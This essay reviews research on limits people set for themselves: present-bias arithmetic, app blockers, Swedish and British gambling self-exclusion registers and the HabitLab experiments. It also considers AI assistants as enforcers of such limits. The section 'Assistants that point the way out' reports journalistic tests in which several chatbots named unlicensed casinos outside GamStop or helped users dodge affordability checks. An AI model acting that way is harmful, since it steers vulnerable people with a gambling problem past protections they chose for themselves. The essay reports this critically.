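# How people get round limits they set for themselves, and how firmly an AI assistant should hold them

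## Self-set limits and why people ask for them

A self-set limit is a restriction that a person places on their own later behaviour and can in principle remove. People set such limits on spending, drinking, gambling and their use of phones and computers. They get help from friends, banks, blocking apps and, lately, AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a person tells an assistant on Sunday to keep them off a video site on weekday evenings, and gives it control of their browser so that it can. On Tuesday evening, after a long day, they ask it to make an exception.

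A limit's enforcer is whatever applies it, which may be an app, a website, a company, another person or, as here, an AI assistant. A plea, such as Tuesday's message, is a request to the enforcer to lift a limit that is in force or make an exception to it. A bypass is any way of doing what the limit was meant to stop. The same person set the limit and wants out of it, so the assistant has to work out which of that person's wishes to serve.

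### Why people bind themselves

Standard consumer theory can't explain Sunday's request. In that theory, an extra option can't leave people worse off, because they can always turn it down. In his Nobel lecture, *From Cashews to Nudges*, Thaler (2018) describes a dinner he hosted as a graduate student in economics, where he took away a bowl of cashews after his guests had eaten half of it. The guests, who were also economists, thanked him and then began to ask how losing an option could have pleased them.

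His answer, worked out with Hersh Shefrin, was to treat a person as an organisation with an internal conflict of interest. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, gave each period of time its own "doer", who acts and cares only about satisfaction in that period, and put a single "planner" above them, who cares about all the periods. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend it. The planner can respond with rules, which take options away from the doer, or with guilt, which Thaler compares to a tax on consumption because it reduces the pleasure of every bite. A rule doesn't reduce that pleasure and, once in place, needs little willpower, but somebody has to enforce it and somebody has to say in advance what counts as a fair exception.

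Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, puts numbers on the same conflict. Economists usually write it with a formula known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, sets out like this:

U(t) = u(t) + β × [δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + δ³·u(t+3) + …]

Here u(t) is the pleasure or pain felt in period t, and U(t) is how good the whole future looks from that period. The number δ is ordinary patience, which over a few days is so close to 1 that Laibson sets it to 1. β is the weight on all future periods, and it is below 1 for anyone with present bias. Because β shrinks all future periods equally, it doesn't affect a choice between two future days until one of them becomes today.

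Suppose an evening of videos brings 5 units of pleasure at once and takes away 7 the next day, through lost sleep and undone work, and suppose β is 0.6. On Sunday both the pleasure and the loss lie ahead, so the evening is worth 0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2, and the person asks the assistant to rule it out. On Tuesday night the pleasure is immediate and only the loss lies ahead, so the evening is worth 5 − 0.6 × 7 = +0.8, and the person wants an exception. Their preference has reversed because the pleasure is now immediate, not because they have learned anything new about the videos or their need for sleep.

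The same arithmetic gives the range in which a limit is useful. If the later harm is 7, the reversal happens when the evening's pleasure is between 4.2 and 7. Below 4.2, the person isn't tempted even on the night. Above 7 (a live broadcast of a friend's concert, perhaps), the evening would have looked worthwhile on Sunday too, so a rule against it would block something the planner wanted. Inside the range, any hindrance that outweighs the pull of the moment, 0.8 in the example, will keep the person off the site.

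A person also has to expect this, or they would not set the limit. Laibson separates sophisticated agents, who know that their later selves will choose differently, from naive ones, who expect to carry out today's plan and so see no reason to limit themselves. Partially naive agents know they are biased but believe their β is higher than it is. Suppose the person in the example believes it is 0.7. On Sunday, they predict a pull of 5 − 0.7 × 7 = 0.1 on Tuesday night and ask for a hindrance worth, say, 0.5, which looks ample. The real pull is 0.8, so the limit fails. People who sincerely ask for help with self-control may therefore well ask for too little.

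Demand for such help is less certain than the theory might suggest. Laibson points out that nearly all the evidence of demand for pure commitment comes from experiments with schemes that behavioural economists designed, and that participants who accept a restriction are rarely willing to pay for it. He lists few pure commitments on sale in ordinary markets beyond web-blocking software and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. He adds that many people delete apps to stop themselves using them, and estimates that deleting a chess app has saved him thousands of hours.

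The wish for limits may be strongest with digital media. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, cite a study in which people said they failed to resist media use 76% of the time, against about 30% for smoking and for alcohol. They also surveyed 606 American YouTube users, recruited without any mention of cutting down, and found that about half were trying to change their use of the site or planned to within a month. Wanting to change is weaker than wanting to be stopped, but telling an assistant to enforce a rule costs almost nothing, which removes the obstacle that Laibson's evidence points to.

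### Which self is right

A change of preference doesn't by itself show that the earlier preference deserves protection. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner but by dinner time wants meat. Even if he knows his preference will change, that doesn't settle which he should buy when he shops at three. They also imagine a man who always orders more than he can eat because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, but who would order the right amount if he phoned at three. It makes sense to bind this man's later self, because he himself regards the later choice as distorted.

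The later self sometimes knows more than the one who set the limit. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) describes a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training session to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. The contract is good for her only if the threat is large enough to keep her running and she was right, before setting off, that the run was worth the effort. If the threat is too small, she walks anyway and loses the money. She may also have misjudged the effort, because when she signed she may have forgotten how much the last run hurt, whereas during the run she can feel how hard it is. Bryan and colleagues conclude that her choices alone can't show when she was better informed. Some economists trust both choices and let the earlier one stand because it came first, while others treat one of them as a mistake and then have to say which.

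It is useful for an enforcer to distinguish a lapse from a considered change, which is a change of mind that the person would still endorse after the temptation has passed. Tuesday's plea probably reflects a considered change if the person has just found out that the next day's exam covers a lecture posted on the video site, and probably a lapse if they are tired and bored, though they might type the same sentence in either case.

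### Soft limits, hard limits and the tools that apply them

A commitment device is an arrangement by which a person makes a later choice harder, more expensive or impossible for themselves. Bryan and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to define the term by looking at the arrangement alone, because motive matters. For example, painting one's nails with bitter varnish to stop biting them is a commitment device, but painting them pink isn't. Similarly, an assistant can't tell from the wording alone whether "Keep your answers short" is a matter of taste, which the user can simply drop later, or a student's attempt to stop outsourcing essays.

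A soft limit is one that the person can override with some effort, delay or discomfort (such as embarrassment), together called friction. A hard limit is one that they can't override while it lasts. Bryan and colleagues also put commitments on a spectrum, though they tend to reserve "hard" for those with money at stake. Lukoff and colleagues give an example of each kind of limit. Apple's Screen Time, the iPhone's built-in limiter, shows a warning when time is up, with a button marked "Ignore Limit". Freedom, a program for computers, blocks websites with no override option.

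A large market lies between the two. *Self-Control in Cyberspace*, by Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2019), is the fullest review of it and covers 367 apps and browser extensions. The researchers collected search results from the Google Play, Apple and Chrome stores in August 2018 and coded what each tool offered. Many tools did more than one thing, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of feature | Share of tools | Examples |
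|---|---|---|
| Blocking or removing distractions | 74% | Locking a site after a daily allowance; hiding Facebook's newsfeed |
| Self-tracking | 38% | Charts of time spent; a visible countdown |
| Goal advancement | 35% | A to-do list in place of the newsfeed; reminders of the task in hand |
| Reward or punishment | 22% | A virtual tree that suffers if the user picks up the phone; a fine for over an hour on Facebook |

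Most blockers did nothing to stop users from removing the block. Only 50 tools, 14% of the total, made removal harder. Half of those did not let users end a session early. Others required a password or a tedious task, were hard to uninstall, or imposed a wait before any change took effect. The Chrome extension Focusly required users to type a sequence of 46 arrow keys without a mistake. Lyngs and colleagues say such features raise an ethical question about how far a tool should hold its users to their past preferences. They worked from descriptions, screenshots and videos in the stores, so their counts show what developers were building in 2018 but provide very little evidence about what helps.

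### What changes when the enforcer is an AI assistant

Nearly every tool of that generation applied a fixed rule to a site or an app, which works badly on a site like YouTube that holds both lectures and comedy clips. In the survey by Lukoff and colleagues, only about a third of the goals people named were about watching less, while about half were about watching different things. A timer can't be set for the second kind of goal. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight people who had used blockers or time trackers, seven of whom were dissatisfied. One had switched off a blocker to study English on YouTube, got distracted and wasted more time than before.

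Choi and colleagues then built a tool that can tell the difference, at least some of the time. The user types an intention, such as studying, and clarifies it by answering two questions generated by a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT). Every two seconds, the system compares the intention with a screenshot, the application's title and the web address, and scores the activity from 0 to 1 for distraction. When the user drifts, they get a polite notification they can dismiss. The tool was right 88% of the time on a test set of recorded computer use. However, the off-task examples in that set were made by pairing one session's activity with another session's intention, and may be easier to detect than real drifting. In a three-week trial with 22 people, participants spent about 10% of their time off task, compared with 17% when they had a simple reminder. Those estimates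 also came from a language model, so they should be treated with some caution. Because the tool never blocks anything, the trial didn't test how well a model would decide which exceptions to allow.

Still, this ability is directly relevant to the old objection to strict rules. Shefrin and Thaler thought one reason people don't bind themselves more often is that legitimate exceptions are hard to define in an uncertain world. An assistant can consider an exception when it comes up, so the person doesn't have to foresee it on Sunday. It can allow the exam lecture and keep blocking the comedy clips.

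But an enforcer that can recognise a good reason has to take reasons as input, and people can give it bad ones. A simple blocker with no override can't be persuaded, because it doesn't accept reasons. Shefrin and Thaler use the analogy of a bank owner who decides on loans with a scoring formula and a personal interview, which catches things the formula misses. If the owner hands the job to an employee who doesn't share the profits, the owner may do better to drop the interview, or to stop the employee from deciding certain cases, such as loans to the employee's friends. An assistant that weighs exceptions is doing the equivalent of the interview. It doesn't crave videos, but most of what it knows about Tuesday's circumstances comes from the person who does.

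By 2026 people could set limits through AI in several ways. The simplest is a standing instruction, which OpenAI applies immediately to all of a user's ChatGPT conversations and Anthropic applies to all of a user's conversations with Claude. Tutoring modes give hints and questions instead of answers. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes one that students can turn on and off during a conversation. App blockers such as Locus and PhoneLockAI make users explain to a language model why they want access. A spending cap limits how much an agent, an AI system that buys or books things on someone's behalf, can spend without new approval.

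Whichever form the limit takes, the person on Tuesday night has three ways round it:

- Going elsewhere: they open the video site on a phone, in another browser or through another assistant that has no record of Sunday's instruction.
- Changing the settings: they delete the instruction, loosen it or switch the mode off.
- Arguing: they leave the limit in place and try to persuade the assistant that tonight is an exception.

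## Switching to another tool, account or provider

On Tuesday evening, the person may use their phone instead of arguing with the assistant, which can apply Sunday's rule only in the laptop browser it controls. If they watch the videos on the phone, the assistant's record will show no visits to the site that evening, and the assistant may mistakenly congratulate them in the morning.

Displacement means moving a restricted behaviour somewhere the limit doesn't cover. The limit stays in force and nobody has to ask for an exception, so it can look far more successful than it is. How much this matters depends on how much of the behaviour moves and whether it does more harm in the new place.

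### What an enforcer can see

A blocker on a laptop works only on that laptop. A limit attached to an account can follow the person to their phone, but not to a second account or to a site they use without signing in. A limit set in a chat with an AI assistant usually covers only that conversation, so a student who types "give me hints, not answers" can open a new one and ask for the whole essay. A standing instruction applies to new conversations too, but only within one company's assistant.

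To close every gap, an enforcer would have to recognise the person on all their devices, link all their accounts and get its competitors to apply the same limit. No AI company can do this alone, and someone who only wants to spend fewer evenings watching videos might reasonably object to that much surveillance. Some governments have done something close to this for gambling, by setting up registers that let a person block themselves from every licensed gambling website in the country with one request. Gambling is therefore the best-documented case of what people do when a limit covers nearly everything except providers outside the law's reach.

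### How a national register works

Sweden opened its self-exclusion register, Spelpaus ("gambling break"), in January 2019, alongside a new licensing law. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) describes how it works. An adult signs up on a government website with an official electronic ID and chooses one, three or six months, or an indefinite exclusion that they can end after a year. Licensed sites check the register whenever someone tries to gamble, and turn away anyone on it. People can extend their exclusion but can't cancel it early, so Spelpaus is a hard limit on licensed sites. Licence holders also may not send direct marketing to people on the register.

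Earlier self-exclusion schemes usually covered one casino or website. People had to sign up with each company separately, which meant visiting the places they were trying to avoid, and they could always find a new site within a few clicks. Håkansson and Widinghoff cite a review of schemes at physical casinos in which 12% to 75% of excluded people, depending on the study, gambled elsewhere. Spelpaus, the Swedish self-exclusion register, covers around 80 companies at once. It leaves out lottery tickets sold in shops and the small-stakes tables in some restaurants, and it can't cover companies without a Swedish licence. According to *Årsredovisning 2025*, the annual report of the Swedish regulator Spelinspektionen, 134,484 people were on the register, compared with about 50,000 in 2020.

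GamStop lets people in Britain exclude themselves from online gambling with all licensed companies, which have to take part. The Gambling Commission, the national regulator, says over half a million people have signed up. In May 2025 it suspended an operator for not participating. A standing instruction to an AI assistant has no such backing, because no law requires a second assistant to ask whether the user has set a limit with the first.

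### How many people gamble anyway

Three Swedish studies have counted people who gambled while on the register. Håkansson and Widinghoff surveyed online gamblers from a market-research panel in May 2020. Håkansson and Komzia ran a similar survey two years later (*Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, 2023). Miles, Rothschild and colleagues examined the records of a specialist clinic in Malmö (*Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, 2023).

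| Study | Sample | Had used Spelpaus | Gambled while excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Håkansson and Widinghoff | 997 people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year | 65 | 25 (38%) |
| Håkansson and Komzia | 1,505 people who had gambled at least once in the past year | 135 | 65 (49%) |
| Miles and colleagues | 193 new patients, January 2019 to August 2021 | 114 | 67 (59%) |

These figures probably overstate how often the register fails, because people whose exclusion worked have less reason to go to a clinic. The surveys have a milder version of the same problem, because both recruited only people who had gambled in the past year. They would rarely include someone who joined the register when it opened and then stopped gambling completely.

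The rise from 38% to 49% isn't good evidence of a trend either. The second survey included more casual gamblers, and its respondents had had two more years to slip. With samples this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

Nor does every breach involve an unlicensed site. The surveys asked which games people had played, not which company had provided them. In 2020, 13 of the 25 had played online casino games, but nine had bought lottery tickets in person, which Spelpaus never promised to prevent. In 2022, 40 of the 65 had played online casino games and 21 had played lotteries. (Håkansson and Komzia give the casino share as 82%, which fits a total of 49 people. Out of 65, it would be 62%.)

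The clinic records are better evidence of the routes people take. Of the 67 patients who had gambled while excluded, 40 had used unregistered sites, 14 had used another person's ID and three had gambled in person. The route for the other ten is unknown. So about a quarter of the patients whose route is known got past a legally required identity check, and opening a second account with an AI assistant is much easier than that.

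### Why people go to unlicensed sites

Self-exclusion is only one reason to leave the licensed market. The third phase of the Gambling Commission's research series *Illegal online gambling* (2026) looked for the "push factors" that send people to illegal sites. An article on an industry website, Gambling.com's *Access Friction Pushes Players To Illegal Sites* (2026), picks out two from the findings: searches for sites outside GamStop, and wariness of data checks. The second makes it harder to close the gaps in a limit, because a register can't block people without identifying them, and some people will leave to avoid that kind of checking.

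Most people who use illegal gambling sites seem to use them in addition to licensed ones. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling*, reports that the Commission found 3,426 payments to illegal operators in the bank data of people who had agreed to share it. Most of the people who made these payments also kept gambling with licensed companies. GamStop would have blocked anyone signed up to it from the licensed websites, so most of this group were probably not evading a limit they had set themselves.

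Self-exclusion is more prominent in the Swedish evidence. Spelinspektionen's *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026) estimates that 84% of gambling in the competitive part of the market took place within the licensing system in 2025. In the survey behind the report, one of the main reasons people gave for gambling outside the system was that they were or had been on Spelpaus, Sweden's self-exclusion register. The other main reasons were that they believed they had better chances of winning there and that they wanted games licensed companies don't offer.

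The Gambling Commission says that much of the illegal operators' activity targets people who have excluded themselves from legal gambling, and that the volume of advertising aimed at them is significant. Someone who joins GamStop may therefore see advertisements for ways round it when their resolve weakens.

### Assistants that point the way out

An AI assistant can also help someone get round a limit that someone else enforces. In March 2026, the Guardian and Investigate Europe, a journalism cooperative, published a test of this in the UK. According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds*, the reporters gave Microsoft Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini six prompts about unlicensed casinos and got all five to recommend illegal operators. Meta AI described the restrictions of GamStop, the UK's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, as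 "a real pain".

Investigate Europe also ran a wider test, which Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) report in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*. Over two weeks, reporters in ten countries asked seven assistants for, among other things, the casinos with the biggest bonuses and sites that didn't ask for proof of age. Three-quarters of the replies recommended sites without a European licence. When the reporters asked for the top ten online casinos not on GamStop, all seven assistants named sites that might get round the scheme. Some added warnings. ChatGPT told players to do their own safety checks before joining an offshore site, but that advice is ill-suited to someone who may have asked to be kept away from casinos altogether.

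Claude was the most likely of the seven to avoid naming unlicensed operators. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and had given factual information and lawful alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with the reporters' account of the GamStop request. Paulo Dimas, who runs the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese research organisation, said illegal operators publish so much promotional text that models trained on it learn to reproduce their sales language. This would explain the enthusiastic tone of some replies, but the reporters could not test it.

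For its article *How ChatGPT and AI chatbots help punters to bypass affordability checks*, the Racing Post asked six AI assistants where to bet without these checks, which look at the finances of customers who spend heavily. Claude and Perplexity declined to help. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended unlicensed bookmakers, while Meta AI named none but suggested what to search for.

Regulators and bookmakers impose financial checks, so a customer who wants to avoid one may simply value their privacy. GamStop, by contrast, applies only to people who have signed up to it. Somebody who asks for casinos outside GamStop probably has a self-set limit in force, because anyone else can use the licensed sites. The assistant can infer this from the question without access to the register. Yet Claude, which declined the Racing Post's request, was among the seven that named sites in answer to the GamStop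 request. The tests took place separately, so a change in the model between them could also explain the different responses.

These tests established what the assistants would say to reporters who pressed them, but didn't measure how many people on GamStop ask such questions, or how many of those would have found a site anyway through a search engine or an advertisement. A refusal would leave those routes open, but it would add some friction when the person is looking for a way round their limit. It would also do little harm, since hardly anyone without a self-set limit needs the answer.

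### How much of the behaviour moves

Kovacs, Gregory and colleagues (2019), in *Conservation of Procrastination*, tested whether limiting time on one site only sends people to another, as would happen if they wanted to waste a fixed amount of time. They used HabitLab, a browser extension and Android app that they had built. Users chose the sites or apps on which they wanted to spend less time, and HabitLab interrupted their visits with small obstacles, such as a count of the day's visits or a request to write down why they had come.

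Each week, the researchers randomly assigned each chosen site or app to have HabitLab interrupt either every visit or about one in five. This let them check whether time elsewhere rose when interruptions became more frequent. After excluding people who left before seeing an interruption, they had data from 1,790 browser users and 782 phone users.

In the browser, frequent interruptions cut daily time on a chosen site by 8%, from 313 seconds to 288. Time on other sites also fell. Using a model, the researchers estimated it at 3,667 seconds a day with no interruptions and 3,096 with one on every visit to a chosen site, a drop of about 16%. Kovacs and colleagues think this is because the sites people most often chose, such as Facebook and Reddit, are full of links to other sites, so people who spend less time on them come across fewer links to click on.

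The phone results are less clear, partly because the paper's figures are inconsistent. According to its text, frequent interruptions cut time on a chosen app by 37%, from 375 seconds a day to 235, but the regression table gives a coefficient of −0.045 on the logarithm of time, which implies a cut of only about 4%. The researchers found no significant change in time on other apps and concluded that the interruptions affected only the chosen app.

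That conclusion may be too confident. The coefficient for other apps was +0.035, with a p-value of 0.07, so a small rise is quite possible. That coefficient also applies to much more time than the one for the chosen apps. Using the paper's baselines, I estimate roughly 190 fewer seconds a day on all the chosen apps together and 380 more on everything else. The second number is too uncertain to rely on, and "everything else" includes maps and work email. But these results can't rule out that phone users simply moved their time to other apps.

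Only 82 people gave usable data from both devices, and they are the most relevant group for judging whether people switch from one to the other. Interruptions in the browser had no significant effect on phone use. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 7% in time on the chosen phone apps to a rise of about 22%, so the study could easily have missed a good deal of switching. It didn't cover tablets or television.

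HabitLab also mostly interrupted people rather than blocking them. Someone who has to write a sentence before opening Facebook can write it and carry on, which is often easier than fetching another device. Someone who can't get in at all has more reason to go elsewhere. The browser result is good evidence that people don't have a fixed quota of time to waste, but a strict block might well cause more displacement than HabitLab did.

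### When a leaky limit still helps

A limit can be worth having even if people partly get round it. Suppose someone who loses £400 a month on licensed gambling sites excludes themselves, then loses £100 a month on unlicensed ones instead. They still lose £300 a month less than before. A survey would count them as someone who gambled while excluded, along with someone who moved the whole £400 and someone who bought one lottery ticket. The 49% in the 2022 survey is therefore a share of people, and doesn't measure how much of their gambling continued.

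Evidence on how much people gamble after exclusion is more encouraging. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* followed people excluded from gambling in Switzerland through three surveys, alongside a control group. The excluded gamblers gambled less often, for less time and with less money, and the reductions were still there 12 months later. Håkansson and Widinghoff cite an earlier study in which problem-gambling scores improved after self-exclusion, though they improved less among people who had breached it. In interviews for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, people who had used Spelpaus described major advantages, though breaches remained a problem.

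The £300 saving assumes that a pound lost on an unlicensed site does no more harm than a pound lost on a licensed one. To drop that assumption, let d be the share of the behaviour that moves and h the harm that each unit does in the new place, relative to the old one. The harm that remains, as a share of the original harm, is then:

remaining harm = d × h

In the example, d is 0.25. If h is 1, a quarter of the harm remains, and if h is 2, half of it does. At h = 4, the harm is the same as before the exclusion, and above that it is greater. The more of the behaviour that moves, the lower this threshold is. If 80% of the gambling moved, the exclusion would increase the harm if the new sites were more than 1.25 times as harmful.

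None of these studies measures h for gambling, but there are good reasons to think it is above 1. Peigné and Portocarrero point out that unlicensed casinos don't offer the same protections as legal ones and may expose players to fraud. They don't have to check a register or apply the deposit limits and waiting periods that can slow someone's gambling on a bad evening. The people most exposed may also be the most vulnerable. The Gambling Commission found higher use of illegal sites among people whose scores on a standard questionnaire indicate problem gambling. So a register can help most people who join it but leave a few worse off.

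The same calculation applies to limits an AI assistant enforces. A student who asks for only hints but takes one question in ten to another assistant for a full answer keeps about 90% of the benefit, because the second assistant's answers are no worse for them than the first's. Someone with health anxiety might tell their assistant to refuse all questions about symptoms. If half the questions move to a forum where strangers trade frightening stories, the limit does more harm than good if the forum is more than twice as bad for them as the assistant was. A rule that allows one short, calm answer a day might work better, since fewer questions would go to the forum.

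## Turning the limit down or off

Instead of fetching their phone on Tuesday evening, the person may open the assistant's settings, delete Sunday's instruction and watch the videos on the laptop. This is easy, because the person who set the limit is usually free to change it. If they watched on the phone, the laptop's limit would still apply on Wednesday, but deleting the instruction removes the limit until they write another.

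People can also weaken a limit gradually, for example by replacing a block with a warning. The most detailed record of how this happens over months comes from HabitLab, a browser extension that interrupts visits to sites its users have chosen.

### How HabitLab's users lowered the difficulty

*Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) reports three studies of unpaid HabitLab users who had found it by themselves. When they installed it, users chose either no interventions (HabitLab would only track their time) or easy, medium or hard ones. An easy intervention might show a timer at the top of the screen, and a medium one might hide Facebook's newsfeed until the user clicked to see it. One hard intervention closed the tab when a countdown ran out. Three experienced users had sorted the interventions into these levels. They agreed only moderately, but the interventions they rated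 harder shortened Facebook visits more.

Users saw the question again on later visits to the chosen sites, and their answer determined what happened on that visit. So the first choice is like Sunday's request to the assistant, and the later ones are like Tuesday's, because users made them when they were already trying to open the site.

Of the 8,372 people who answered the question at installation, most wanted some intervention. "Easy" was the most popular level and "none" the least. Among the 1,240 people who went on to make at least 200 choices, many tried several levels at first, then settled on easier and easier ones. By the 200th choice, 73% were choosing no intervention, though they still had HabitLab installed and were still answering its question.

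The 73% covers only people who reached 200 choices, so it leaves out those who uninstalled the tool early. People who visited their chosen sites most often reached 200 fastest. Someone who always chose "none" also had less reason to uninstall, because the tool rarely bothered them.

Present bias explains why people chose weaker limits in the moment than they had planned, but not why their choices kept getting weaker. If the weight on the future, β, stays at 0.6, a visit should be as tempting on the 200th evening as on the first, so something else must have changed. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that some people may have installed HabitLab to get through a deadline and cared less about distraction once it had passed. In that case, choosing a weaker limit would be a considered decision. Interventions may also lose their effect as people get used to them, leaving only the annoyance. The logs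 recorded what people chose but not why, so they can't distinguish these explanations from a gradual loss of resolve.

### How often to ask

An enforcer that regularly asks people whether to keep a limit gives them chances to drop it, but one that never asks may hold them to a setting they no longer want. In their second study, Kovacs and colleagues tested both possibilities by randomly assigning 1,108 people to see the difficulty question on every visit, half of visits, a quarter of visits or none. When the question didn't appear, HabitLab used the person's most recent answer, so people who were never asked kept the level they had picked at installation.

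The experiment ran for 528 days, and the analysis includes 1,029 departures, so nearly everyone left. The table shows how quickly each group left compared with the people who saw the question on every visit. A number below 1 means that group left more slowly.

| How often the question appeared | Relative rate of leaving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit | 1 | (comparison group) |
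| Half of visits | 0.91 | 0.78 to 1.08 |
| A quarter of visits | 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.92 |
| Never | 0.93 | 0.78 to 1.12 |

Only the group that saw the question on a quarter of visits clearly differed from the comparison group. Kovacs and colleagues think an occasional question reminds people that the tool is there and gives them a sense of control, while a constant one annoys them. Many users had told the researchers they uninstalled HabitLab because it asked too often.

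The evidence that asking occasionally is better than never asking is weaker. The researchers' table doesn't compare those two groups directly, but a rough calculation from its figures suggests that people who were sometimes asked left about 16% more slowly than people who never were, which is on the edge of what chance could produce. Still, people who were never asked, and so were held to their original choice, left about as fast as people who could drop it on every visit.

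People took a median of 1.55 seconds to answer the question. The researchers showed it on a random half of visits, and those visits were no longer or shorter than the others. This doesn't show that offering people a way out is harmless, because on the visits without a question, HabitLab applied the person's last answer. For many people that answer would already have been "none", so they may have had little left to escape from.

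### Why people asked to be asked again

In the third study, Kovacs and colleagues added a second question after users chose a difficulty, which was whether HabitLab should ask about it again on the next visit or after an hour, a day or a week. Until then, HabitLab would keep applying the level they had picked. The researchers collected 31,979 observations from 644 people over 385 days.

The most common combination of answers in HabitLab was no intervention now and another question on the next visit, although people who simply wanted to be left alone could have chosen no intervention and no questions for a week. Overall, "next visit" was the most popular answer to the second question, about when to ask again, at 44%. Among the 349 people who answered at least ten times, its share rose slightly over the first three answers and then stayed fairly stable. In the first study, however, once people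 got into the habit of choosing no intervention, they only occasionally chose anything else.

Kovacs and colleagues compare this to pressing a snooze button. They think people wanted the visit but also wanted to keep seeing themselves as cutting down. By asking for the question again, people could treat each visit as a short break from the plan. Some may also have found the question useful as a reminder, although it had no measurable effect on the length of their visits.

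The combination, which the researchers call seemingly irrational, makes sense for someone who underestimates their own present bias. In the earlier example, an evening of videos is worth +0.8 on the night itself and −1.2 when it is still a day away. So on Tuesday, the person wants no limit tonight and a limit tomorrow. HabitLab didn't offer that option, because any level it saved also applied tonight. Choosing "hard" for a week would have brought a hard intervention immediately, and choosing "none" for a week would have removed tomorrow's limit too. "None, and ask me again" was the closest they could get.

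It also suggests that many of these people had not thought the change through. Someone who had decided that their Facebook use was fine would have little reason to want the question raised again.

### Why one exception can lead to another

Making an exception to a limit tonight may make people less likely to keep it tomorrow, even if they expect to return to it. In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, the psychiatrist Ainslie compares a person's repeated choices to a prisoner's dilemma played many times. Two players do best over the long run if both cooperate, but each can gain in any one round by cheating, and neither has much reason to cooperate with a partner they expect to cheat. In Ainslie's version, the players are the same person on successive evenings. If the person gives in on Tuesday, they have less reason to expect restraint on Wednesday, and so less reason to make the effort then.

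This is how a personal rule can work without an enforcer. It raises the stakes of a single evening by attaching later evenings to it. In the example, watching tonight brings a net gain of 0.8, while each later evening of watching, seen from Tuesday, brings a loss of 1.2. There are three weekday evenings left. If a lapse tonight raises the chance of a lapse on each of them by q, the person has reason to hold out when:

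3 × q × 1.2 > 0.8

This is true when q is above about 0.22. The person only has to believe that one lapse makes each remaining evening about 22 percentage points more likely to go wrong, not that it will ruin the week.

*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that tested whether people think this way. For each participant, the experimenters first found two sums of money where the participant would take the smaller today over the larger in six days, but preferred the larger when both were ten days further off. They then offered the immediate choice again and explained that it would come up four more times, ten days apart, and that participants could choose differently each time. This time, 33% switched to waiting. When the experimenters also suggested that today's choice was the best guide to the later ones, 46% switched, though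 the difference from 33% could be due to chance. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84% chose to wait.

Most people wanted the patient series, but only a minority treated a free choice today as if it settled the later ones. The experiment shows that expecting to set a precedent can help people resist, but it didn't follow anyone from a first lapse to a second, so we can't tell from it what happens to people who give in.

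### Learning one's own strength of will

Ainslie says less about why a lapse should make the next one more likely, when the person is just as free the next day. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people don't know how strong their will is and find out by watching what they do. People also remember whether they gave in to a craving better than they remember how it felt, so they treat a lapse as evidence about what kind of person they are.

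In their model, a person first decides whether to try at all. If they try, they later face a stronger temptation and either hold out or give in. They will try only if their confidence, ρ, which is the probability they put on being strong-willed, is above the level at which:

ρ × (B − c) + (1 − ρ) × b = a/γ

B − c is the value of holding out, after subtracting the discomfort. b is the value of trying and then giving in, and a is the value of not trying. Not trying looks better than it is because its reward comes at once, and dividing a by γ, a number below 1, accounts for this.

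Suppose holding out is worth 7, trying and giving in is worth 3, not trying is worth 2.4, and γ is 0.6. Even a failed attempt is better than no attempt, but on the night, not trying feels worth 4 (2.4 ÷ 0.6). The person will therefore try only if they think there is at least a 25% chance that they are strong-willed.

Now suppose their confidence on Tuesday is only 20%, and that a weak-willed person would hold out on three such evenings in four. If they hold out, their confidence rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75), or 25%, just enough to make trying again on Wednesday worthwhile. If they give in and remember it, their confidence falls to zero, because strong-willed people never give in in this version of the model, and they don't try on Wednesday. Real people presumably draw milder conclusions from one bad evening, but it still lowers their confidence.

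Fear of that loss holds a weak-willed person back on Tuesday. In the example, the loss is at most 0.6, the difference between trying and failing on Wednesday (3) and not trying (2.4). If they remember only half their lapses, the deterrent falls to 0.3. Keeping a record is therefore useful even when it restricts nothing. Bénabou and Tirole cite Ainslie's observation that patients who write down their impulsive acts commit fewer of them.

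If a blocker keeps someone off a site all month, they don't learn whether they could have stayed away without it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, outside control can therefore harm people with moderate confidence, who might have built up more by succeeding unaided. It helps people with very little confidence and makes no difference to those with plenty.

HabitLab's results fit this account only in part. A gradual loss of confidence could explain why people kept choosing easier interventions. But people who had lost faith in themselves would have had little reason to ask for the question again on their next visit. Many users seem to have stayed hopeful after dozens of lapses, more as if they had learned too little from them than too much. The logs also can't show whether one lapse caused the next, because nobody randomly assigned users to take or refuse an exception.

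### When an exception stays an exception

A lapse is evidence of weak will only to the extent that a strong-willed person would have acted differently. If the person watches a lecture on Tuesday for Wednesday's exam, they needn't think less of themselves. The same goes for using an exception they planned on Sunday, such as one free evening a week. A strong-willed person would use it too, so it sets no precedent.

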